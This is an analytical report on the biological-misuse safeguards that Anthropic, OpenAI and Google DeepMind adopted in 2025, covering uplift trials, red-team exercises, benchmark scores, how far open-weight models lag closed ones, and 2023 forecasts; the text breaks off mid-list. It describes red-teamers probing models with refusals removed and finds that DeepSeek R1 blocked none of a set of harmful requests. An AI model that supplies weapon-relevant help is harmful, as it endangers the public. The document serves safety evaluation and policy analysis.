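The language models in Active Site's laboratory trial came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the same summer, all three companies decided to release their newest systems only with special protection against biological misuse. Anthropic made this decision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI for ChatGPT agent in July and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August.

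The developers acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would let a novice make a weapon, though none claimed to have shown this. Their decisions still help in judging the open-weight models of 2023 and 2024. If the strongest closed models came near the threshold only in mid-2025, weaker models released earlier were probably below it. The strength of this inference depends on the quality of the companies' evidence and on how much weaker the open models were.

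### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 alongside the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 and applied its ASL-3 protections only to Opus 4. It had begun preparing them earlier. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections but that it expected a coming model might.

Much of the evidence comes from a planning trial described in the two models' system card, Anthropic's report on their tests and safeguards. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards and could use its extended reasoning mode and research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

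| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (earlier round, regraded) | Not stated | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic set the limit of acceptable risk at a score 2.8 times the control group's, and the start of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, within the acceptable range. With a control score of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 means a score of 70%, seven points more than the Opus 4 group achieved. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

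This was reasonable for such a small trial. If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4, and from slightly below 1 to about 3 for Sonnet 4. Both ranges include the 2.8 limit, so the trial alone is a weak basis for protecting one model and not the other. Anthropic also said it had tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

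The upper threshold is harder to defend. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique published by Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times a control score of 25% would be 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control. Anthropic did not publish the grading criteria or the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether any model could have reached the threshold.

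Anthropic called exercises like this trial substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, which also depend on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. Every participant made at least one critical error, but Anthropic later reported in a post on biorisk that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group. It concluded that AI could plausibly give a non-expert better help than the internet does. The company used a probabilistic model to estimate what that meant for real attacks.

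### The other evidence on Opus 4

The planning trial was one of several tests, and their results were mixed. In two long virology tasks, Claude worked as an agent to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the ASL-3 level and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, within the range where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation.

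Deloitte's biosecurity specialists red-teamed the models for three days, trying to get dangerous help from them. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each beaten them on 18. Anthropic considers this test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand, so a difference of one question is not meaningful. But the lack of any clear gain over seven months suggests that Anthropic's concern came from what Opus 4 could do with its knowledge over a long task.

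### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It was the first product that OpenAI classified as High capability for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). The classification covers both biological and chemical risks, but OpenAI focuses on biological tests because it considers biological threats more severe.

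OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took precautions because earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High threshold and this one was slightly better. It argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold.

The individual scores were not dramatic:

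- **Virology troubleshooting, with images:** ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including GPT-4o from 2024, beat the human average of 40%.
- **Correcting flawed protocols in short answers:** it had the highest score of any model tested but remained below the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI had previously published a score of 43% for o3 and lowered it after further work to exclude answers that the model could have looked up.
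- **Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting:** every model tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, and none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

Eight outside testers from SecureBio's AI group judged the system roughly equal to o3 on tasks that did not require gathering information from many sources, and better on those that did. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio chose these questions because o3 usually got them wrong, which makes the gap look larger than it would on an ordinary sample.

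OpenAI also had seven specialists test a version without refusals for three to five hours each. They thought it would especially help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. In their view, inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI defines High by help to novices, so some of the help the specialists described does not count toward that threshold.

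### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the critical capability level to warn that a model is approaching it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for helping a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties. The company said it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

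The main reasons were the model's general capabilities and the judgement of fifteen experts, eight from the company and seven from outside. The experts examined what an attacker would need at each stage and estimated how much the model would raise the chances of success and how much time it would save. They concluded that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. Their estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed without the model varied, so the size of the increase in risk is uncertain.

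Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on the multiple-choice tests, including WMDP. Google treats the knowledge in these tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Independent testers found that the model was better at planning but sometimes made errors that only an expert would notice. This closely resembles the weakness that slowed novices in Active Site's trial.

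The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached a separate alert threshold for cyberattacks. Deep Think, an enhanced version that considers several hypotheses in parallel, prompted the biological warning.

### What changed between late 2024 and mid-2025

Better troubleshooting scores alone don't explain why three companies became concerned within three months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already passed the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2024, well before anyone activated stronger safeguards. Ho and Berg also reject Anthropic's description of the test as saturated, because the best score by June 2025, o3's 43.8%, left plenty of room for improvement.

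The larger change was in multi-step work. Developers increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models to reason through a problem before answering, and gave them tools to search, run code and check sources. Google trained Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques and more data on multi-step reasoning. Anthropic used extended reasoning in most of its evaluations of Claude and gave the model specialised biology tools for the long tasks. ChatGPT agent combined o3-style reasoning with a browser and a command line.

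Participants in Anthropic's planning trial could use both extended reasoning and research tools, and nobody measured how much each contributed to the jump from 1.53 to 2.53. In SecureBio's comparison, ChatGPT agent outperformed o3 mainly where it had to combine sources, which suggests that tools were the main cause of its advantage.

Users can add tools to any open-weight model, while reasoning ability takes expensive training. Llama 3.1 with a browser would have had some of the advantages of ChatGPT agent, but it had not been trained to use tools over a long task.

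### Comparison with the open models of 2023 and 2024

The companies mostly compared these systems with their own earlier models, so few published results allow a direct comparison with pre-2025 open-weight models. The table lists several of the tests they used, including InterCode CTF, an easy hacking test with results for both groups.

| Test | Open-weight model from before 2025 | Closed system from mid-2025 | Problem with the comparison |
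|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Qwen2.5 72B: 84% | Deep Think: higher than earlier Gemini models | Test is close to saturation |
| InterCode CTF | Qwen2.5 32B coding model: 58% in one attempt, at least 81% after cheap improvements | Deep Think: 96% (73 of 76), with ten attempts | Different subsets of tasks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | No known score | o3: 43.8%; Opus 4: above the experts' 22.1% | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3 can't read the images |
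| Protocol errors, short answers | No known score | ChatGPT agent: below 42% | OpenAI's own version of the test |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | No known score | ChatGPT agent: between 63% and 80% | Questions are private |
| Planning an attack | Llama 3: no significant gain over the internet | Opus 4: 2.53 times the internet-only score | Different trials, tasks and grading |

The two tests with scores for both open and closed models provide little evidence about weapons capability, since WMDP is nearly saturated and InterCode CTF covers only hacking. The planning trials are more relevant, but Meta's teams had six hours and Anthropic's participants had up to two days. The extra time could explain some of the difference between Llama 3 and Opus 4, and Meta's trial may have been too small to detect a moderate gain.

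Models that have not taken the same biology tests can be compared only by their general ability. DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o beat the average human on OpenAI's virology questions, so V3 might have done well on the text-only ones. But the comparison is DeepSeek's own, and models with equal scores on general tests can differ widely in a specialised subject.

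Anthropic's older models are a better guide to what a strong open model could have done in December 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out after V3 and improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model DeepSeek compared V3 to. Sonnet 3.7 raised plan scores by a factor of 1.53, which would be an increase to about 38% if the control score was 25%. If V3 without refusals was no better than Sonnet 3.7, it probably would have helped a novice planner no more than that. This is some help, and possibly more than Meta's result for Llama 3 would suggest, but Anthropic judged that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections even with the higher score.

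### Whether the decisions were too cautious or too late

The argument that developers overreacted starts with how rare biological attacks are. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If so, a model that spreads those skills may add little danger.

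Sceptics also argue that the companies tested the wrong things. Ho and Berg set out two such objections. The first is that a written test can't measure the manual skill people acquire by practising, and the second is that planning to obtain a laboratory is different from having one. The laboratory trial that Active Site later published partly supports the first objection, because novices with mid-2025 models completed the core sequence about as rarely as those without.

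Ho and Berg accept that the evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still consider Anthropic largely justified in adding safeguards, because the same evaluations leave the danger plausible. Theirs is the stronger position because Anthropic's policy requires protections unless the company can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, and a trial in which plan scores more than doubled can't show that. Wrongly adding safeguards also does much less harm than wrongly omitting them, as long as the filters stay narrow. Anthropic says that its real-time filters block only a small class of harmful information.

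NTI's *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, likewise praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

Other critics think the precautions came too late. If Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper is right that 2024 models could already guide a weapon maker, Anthropic and OpenAI should have acted at least six months sooner, and Meta should not have published Llama 3.1 at all. The evidence from novices doesn't support a claim that strong, but the critics have some support from OpenAI, which rated o3 below High at release and then said in July that its previous models had been on the cusp of High.

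Companies could also draw the line in different places. Ho and Berg consider OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI released it without treating it as High, and nobody knows how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Outsiders sometimes had no evidence to check. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a model card, although the company said it had tested the model beforehand.

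Ho and Berg also note that safeguards create extra work, which gives companies an incentive to test too little or play down what they find. A decision to add safeguards is therefore more credible than a decision that a model doesn't need them. Of the eight companies they reviewed, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information on whether they had run biological evaluations. All four had published open-weight models before 2025, and nobody is known to have run a weapons uplift trial on any of those models.

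### Judgements since the summer of 2025

OpenAI soon extended its precaution to GPT-5, a more widely used model. In the system card, it treated the version that reasons before answering as High in biology and chemistry, again without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In September 2025, Anthropic still applied its real-time biological filters only to its Opus 4 family.

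By then developers were also separating help with known weapons from help with new ones. Anthropic's ASL-4 level covers, among other things, helping moderately resourced state programmes design novel weapons. Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on Anthropic's tests of creative biology and short computational tasks, and Anthropic judged it far from that level. OpenAI asked specialists at Signature Science, a national security company, to try designing new threats with ChatGPT agent. They found that it summarised published work effectively but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing feasible new threats. A model could therefore be near the level for helping novices with known agents while remaining well below the level for new weapons.

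On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to its framework, alongside the existing critical levels.

Test scores have continued to rise. SecureBio assessed one developer's pre-release model with the biological filters switched off, and the model exceeded every human expert score on tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. Its results on longer tasks for AI agents were strong but less conclusive. Scale Labs reported that novices using the leading models of mid-2025 outperformed trained experts on several computer-based biology benchmarks.

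Scores like these make it harder to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* using item response theory, which jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers believe are most relevant to real-world risk.

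## How quickly open models caught up

Nobody is known to have tested an open-weight model from before 2025 in the planning trial that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The time open models take to match closed ones allows an indirect comparison. If that lag is fairly consistent, adding it to Opus 4's release date of 22 May 2025 gives a rough date for the first open model of its level.

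The difficulty is that published estimates of the delay range from about two months to nearly two years.

### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it:

lag = release date of the matching open model − release date of the closed model

Epoch AI scored the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 33% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Mistral's open-weight Mixtral 8x22B matched that score ten months later, in April 2024. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% ten weeks later, in July. Both comparisons use the same test, so the difference between the two lags comes from the choice of closed model.

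Because a single test covers a narrow range of skills, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so researchers must decide how close an open model has to come to count as a match. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamplings of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is lenient, because a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass.

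Researchers can also measure the gap in points instead of months, which can give a very different impression. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 led Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model that Epoch AI had tested, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. But closed models had first passed Phi-4's score only three months earlier, with o1-mini, according to another Epoch AI dataset. The best closed models had just improved sharply, which widened the gap in points much more than the lag in months.

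### How the test and the choice of models change the answer

Estimates of how far DeepSeek-V3, probably the strongest open model of the period, lagged behind closed models depend heavily on the measure used. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data it scored 132.3, a level closed models first passed on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, so the lag was a little over three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. By that measure the lag was 9.8 months, the widest it records.

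The shorter figure fits better with DeepSeek's own comparison of V3 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The disagreement matters less than it seems for judging danger in 2024, since no developer had judged Claude 3 Opus or o1-preview to be near a level that required special biological safeguards.

Open models also look further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 scores from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Developers can train on public questions or very similar material, but not on questions they have never seen. In the same analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, only a month after it was widest in the Artificial Analysis comparison.

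The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI compared Chinese models with American ones, open or closed, and found that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For 2024, the average lag of open models will be shorter if Meta's Llama is included than if only Chinese developers are counted.

Few people can run a model as large as V3 or Llama 3.1 405B at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming chip costing less than $2,500 trailed the frontier by six to 12 months. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. A well-funded group could rent hardware for the larger models, so the shorter lags of those models apply to a capable attacker.

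### From a year to three months

In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's first major estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones. Ben Cottier, who led the research, said the best open model was level with closed models "but with a lag of about one year". Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Epoch AI later gave the range of its early estimate as five to 22 months.

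A year later, Epoch AI estimated a much shorter average lag of 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It had changed how it measured the lag. Faster progress by open models can't fully explain the drop, because most of that period had already passed when Epoch AI made its first estimate.

One change was the more lenient definition of a match. By the later method, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Llama 3.1 caught up only two months later by the earlier method, so the new definition made little difference for GPT-4. It made a larger difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Epoch AI treated Llama 3.1's score of 128.1 as a tie with Sonnet's 130.0, so the lag was one month. If it had required a higher score, the lag could have been six months, ending with DeepSeek-V3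 in December.

The bigger change was in what Epoch AI averaged. The first report relied on single benchmarks and on prominent models such as GPT-4, which was unusually hard to match because OpenAI had moved well ahead of other developers in March 2023. The later estimate averages the lag across every score that both open and closed models had reached, with each point on the index weighted equally. The long wait for an open model to match GPT-4 therefore affects only the scores around GPT-4's level. Open models covered the points above it much faster, between mid-2024 and spring 2025.

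Both figures are therefore reasonable summaries of 2023 and 2024. The public waited more than a year for a downloadable model as capable as GPT-4. But by July 2024 open models had almost closed the gap, and Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 level with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared in September. The average lag of three months doesn't show how much the gap narrowed over the two years.

The lag seems to have grown slightly since then. Epoch AI found that it averaged four months between January and May 2026, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average would be six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than its closed counterpart. The figures for the two periods aren't quite comparable, because for 2026 Epoch AI averaged the lag over days instead of over scores.

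### The lag on cyber tasks

General benchmarks don't measure hacking, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own comparison. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first part used 70 separate tasks at four levels, from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that usually take more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In the second part, the models attacked a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5,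 which was seven months older and had not been the leading model in cyber ability.

Based on these results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The gap had therefore narrowed on AISI's measure, while Epoch AI's general index showed it widening slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months on a separate cyber index in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

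AISI says its figure probably understates the open models' hacking ability slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The lag in biology could be much longer or shorter than the four months in hacking. The figure also does not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models whose cyber scores jumped in April 2026.

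### Dating the first open model at Opus 4's level

With that warning in mind, the table adds each estimate to 22 May 2025.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | Expected date of an open match for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | September 2025 (June to October) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | September or November 2025 |
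| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months | September to December 2025 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | January to March 2026 |
| TIME on Epoch AI, November 2024 | General ability, to late 2024 | About 12 months | May 2026 |

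Most of the estimates fall between September 2025 and March 2026. The older AISI figure comes from open models of about the right date, but it measures hacking rather than general ability. Epoch AI's October 2025 figure measures general ability at the right date, but it uses the lenient definition of a match.

An open model would have had to be almost five months ahead of Anthropic to reach Opus 4's level by the end of 2024, and no estimate shows open models ahead of closed ones. This calculation assumes that Opus 4 was the first closed model to reach the level that matters. If an earlier one reached it unnoticed, an open model could also have reached it earlier. For an open model to do so by the end of 2024, the closed model would have had to get there by the end of September 2024 if the lag was three months, or by the end of 2023 if it was 12 months.

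Brent and McKelvey would say that models reached dangerous capability levels before 2025, since they judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already guide a weapon maker in 2024. The developers' own judgements point to a later date. In April 2025 OpenAI rated o3 below its High level, although it said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. The laboratory trial of novices also counts against the earlier date, because even closed models from mid-2025 brought no measurable improvement on its core tasks.

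The index is a more direct check on general ability. Its scores come from Epoch AI's 2026 data, which have one score for each model across its settings.

| Model | Access | Release | Index score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | December 2024 | 133.1 | 130.2 to 137.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 142.0 | 139.5 to 148.5 |
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2 to 154.3 |
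| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 22 May 2025 | 143.4 | 140.4 to 150.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | July 2025 | 140.6 | 137.2 to 147.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Open | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | November 2025 | 145.6 | 142.4 to 152.1 |

DeepSeek's May update of R1 came out six days after Opus 4 and scored within about a point of it, a gap well inside the margin of error. In the 2025 edition of the index, the update was slightly ahead, with 139.6 against 138.3 for Opus 4 without extended reasoning. On the newer scores, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking passed Opus 4 in July 2025, two months after Opus 4's release.

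That is sooner than nearly every date in the first table because Opus 4 did not lead the index when it came out. OpenAI's o3 was about four points ahead, and o1, from December 2024, had scored 142.8, nearly the same as Opus 4. Qwen3 reached that level about seven months after o1, which is within the usual range. So an open model had Opus 4's general ability by the summer of 2025, though not necessarily its ability in biology.

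### What evaluators found in DeepSeek's models

R1 attracted far more scrutiny from safety researchers than V3 had a month earlier, much of it about refusals. Researchers at Cisco sent R1 a sample of harmful requests from a standard test and reported that it blocked none of them.

In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in one of Anthropic's safety tests. The test checks whether a model will produce information relevant to biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had no blocks at all against doing so. But he said he did not think the models of the time were literally dangerous in this way, though he expected that later ones might be.

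News reports mostly covered the first half of this. The second half is more relevant to an open-weight model, because anyone could have removed R1's refusals if it had had any. Amodei was talking about a competitor, and Anthropic did not publish the test or the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much R1 knew. The independent evidence is R1's reported score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which was well above the expert average and not far below o3's. If the scores are comparable, an open model was close to the best closed ones at virology troubleshooting in January 2025, three months before OpenAI released o3.

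In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models, including both versions of R1, with American models, including Opus 4. It found that the best DeepSeek model trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. It was also much easier to get DeepSeek's models to answer malicious requests. CAISI concentrated on general ability, cyber tasks and security, so its results provide little evidence about how much the models could help with weapons. They do suggest that DeepSeek was further behind on long practical tasks than its scores on science questions implied.

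For biology, the closest thing to a direct comparison in 2025 was OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on several measures, but the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 overall. By August 2025, the best open models were approaching o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level, but had not caught up with it. None of these open models had been tested in a trial with novices.

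RAND reported in 2026 that the open-weight models it tested were comparable to frontier models in biology. This fits the estimated window, which for most measures had closed by the spring of 2026. It would also mean that the biology gap was smaller than the cyber gap, at least on the tests RAND used. The finding doesn't apply to 2024, though, because Llama 3.1 and V3 came out before open developers had adopted the reasoning training that brought R1 and its successors close to o3.

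### Whether a benchmark match is a match in dangerous ability

The main objection to all of these dates is that two models with equal scores on general benchmarks may not be equally dangerous. For example, o3 and o4-mini both score higher than Opus 4 on the index, yet OpenAI released them without the safeguards of its High level, while Anthropic added its own safeguards to Opus 4. The companies may have set different thresholds, but Anthropic also relied on long virology tasks and a planning trial, which are unlike general benchmarks. Matching Opus 4's index score therefore doesn't show that a model would have helped novices write better plans.

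The index may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers push harder for high scores on public ones. It also notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so open models may be further behind the true frontier than a comparison of released models shows. The newsletter Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, and points out that open models are very far behind on unusual tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. But Interconnects calls it naive to attribute their results to this focus alone, because the same models do unexpectedly well on many other tests.

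AISI's results are consistent with open models trailing by more on long tasks, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind on separate hacking problems and nearly seven on the simulated network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. If the same pattern held in biology, an open model equal to Opus 4 on the tasks that worried Anthropic would have arrived later than Qwen3's score suggests, perhaps in late 2025 or early 2026.

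A general index averages over mathematics, coding and much else, so an open model could trail on the index and still be level in virology. R1's score on the virology test looks like an example. Users can also improve an open model for one purpose through fine-tuning and better tools, which neither Epoch AI nor AISI tried to do.

The uncertainty matters less for the models of 2024 because the gap was much larger. DeepSeek-V3 scored ten points below Opus 4 on Epoch AI's newer index, more than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026. It also scored nine points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had judged not to need its stronger protections. If V3's score overstated its ability, the real gap was larger. V3 would have been as useful to a novice as Opus 4 only if it was exceptionally good at biology for a model of its general ability, and there is no published evidence that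 it was. Llama 3.1 405B scored about four points below V3 in the 2025 edition of the index.

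## What was predicted in 2023 and what happened

Estimates of when open models matched Claude Opus 4 rely on hindsight, but in 2023 several researchers, company leaders and officials forecast in writing when language models would become dangerous. Enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts. They also show whether anyone expected the open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 to already be dangerous.

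### The warnings

An early warning came in June 2023 from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Soice, Rocha and colleagues in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. They could use closed models such as GPT-4 and several open ones, including FreedomGPT. The chatbots named four viruses that experts also consider threatening, pointed to published methods and suggested ways to get materials. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would put viruses capable of causing a pandemic within wide reach "as soon as they are credibly identified", even for people with little laboratory experience.

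Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots could not yet help non-experts reliably cause a pandemic, mainly because the public did not know of a suitable virus. They predicted what would happen once scientists identified one, but gave no date.

They acknowledged that their evidence was thin, calling it "a qualitative classroom exercise". They kept no detailed records and had no comparison group working without chatbots. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

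Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known forecast on 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, described Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts, which found that the models of the time could supply some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that newer models would supply every missing step within two to three years unless developers added suitable safeguards.

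Amodei based the timing on a simple formula:

ability ≈ number of chips × speed of chips × effectiveness of the training algorithms

He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, his figures imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. They don't show how much growth would turn a chatbot into a useful guide for a weapon maker. That part of the forecast depended on Anthropic's unpublished study.

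*Propaganda or Science* quotes a similar forecast from an Anthropic blog post. Anthropic warned that models without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time, but that the risk might become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more".

The UK government was more cautious in a paper it published in October 2023 for an international summit on AI safety. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* predicted that AI would mostly amplify existing risks, with the greatest harm coming from cyberattacks, fraud and similar digital threats. It said that AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, but that they would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge. It also said that these barriers had been falling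 and that AI could speed up that trend.

### What the sceptics expected

The blogger 1a3orn made few explicit forecasts in the 2023 review *Propaganda or Science*. The review gives two conditions for restricting open models. The models must offer more than existing sources (its "Principle of Substitution"), and missing information must be a real obstacle (its "Blocker Principle").

Each condition implies a prediction that later evidence can test. If existing sources are an adequate substitute for models, people with a model should do little better than people with only the internet. According to Transformer, early scepticism about AI and biological weapons depended largely on this idea. If something other than knowledge is the main obstacle, attackers should keep failing even as models improve. 1a3orn compares biological weapons to atomic bombs, for which the hard part is getting refined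 uranium. 1a3orn also cites a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who argued that developing a working biological weapon is a far bigger obstacle than learning the basic science.

1a3orn illustrates the Blocker Principle with an imagined case in which missing knowledge accounts for 0.1% of the difficulty, so a model can remove no more than 0.1%. This arithmetic is misleading, because an attacker has to overcome every obstacle and the chances multiply. Suppose one would-be attacker in 100 could work out what to do and one in 100 could get the materials. If the two are independent, one in 10,000 could do both. If a model let half of all would-be attackers work out what to do, one in 200 could do both. Most would still fail for lack of materials, as 1a3orn argues, but the model would have made success 50 times as likely.

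1a3orn also doubted that the AI agents in two 2023 chemistry studies would be "actually useful at all", because experts had built so much of their own knowledge into the agents' tools. 1a3orn accepted Anthropic's warnings as "more than zero evidence" but objected that outsiders couldn't see the data. Anthropic's experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had spent as long searching the internet for the same information.

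The UK paper also predicted, with unusual confidence, that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to hold back the use of AI in sophisticated physical attacks.

### Four separate claims

These forecasts make four kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

- **Models will have the knowledge.** Tests can check this. Forecasts about hacking by AI alone also belong here, because they concern what a model can do unaided.
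- **Models will measurably help people.** Only a trial that compares people with and without a model can check this.
- **Developers will declare a threshold near.** Company announcements settle this, although they show what a company judged, which may be wrong.
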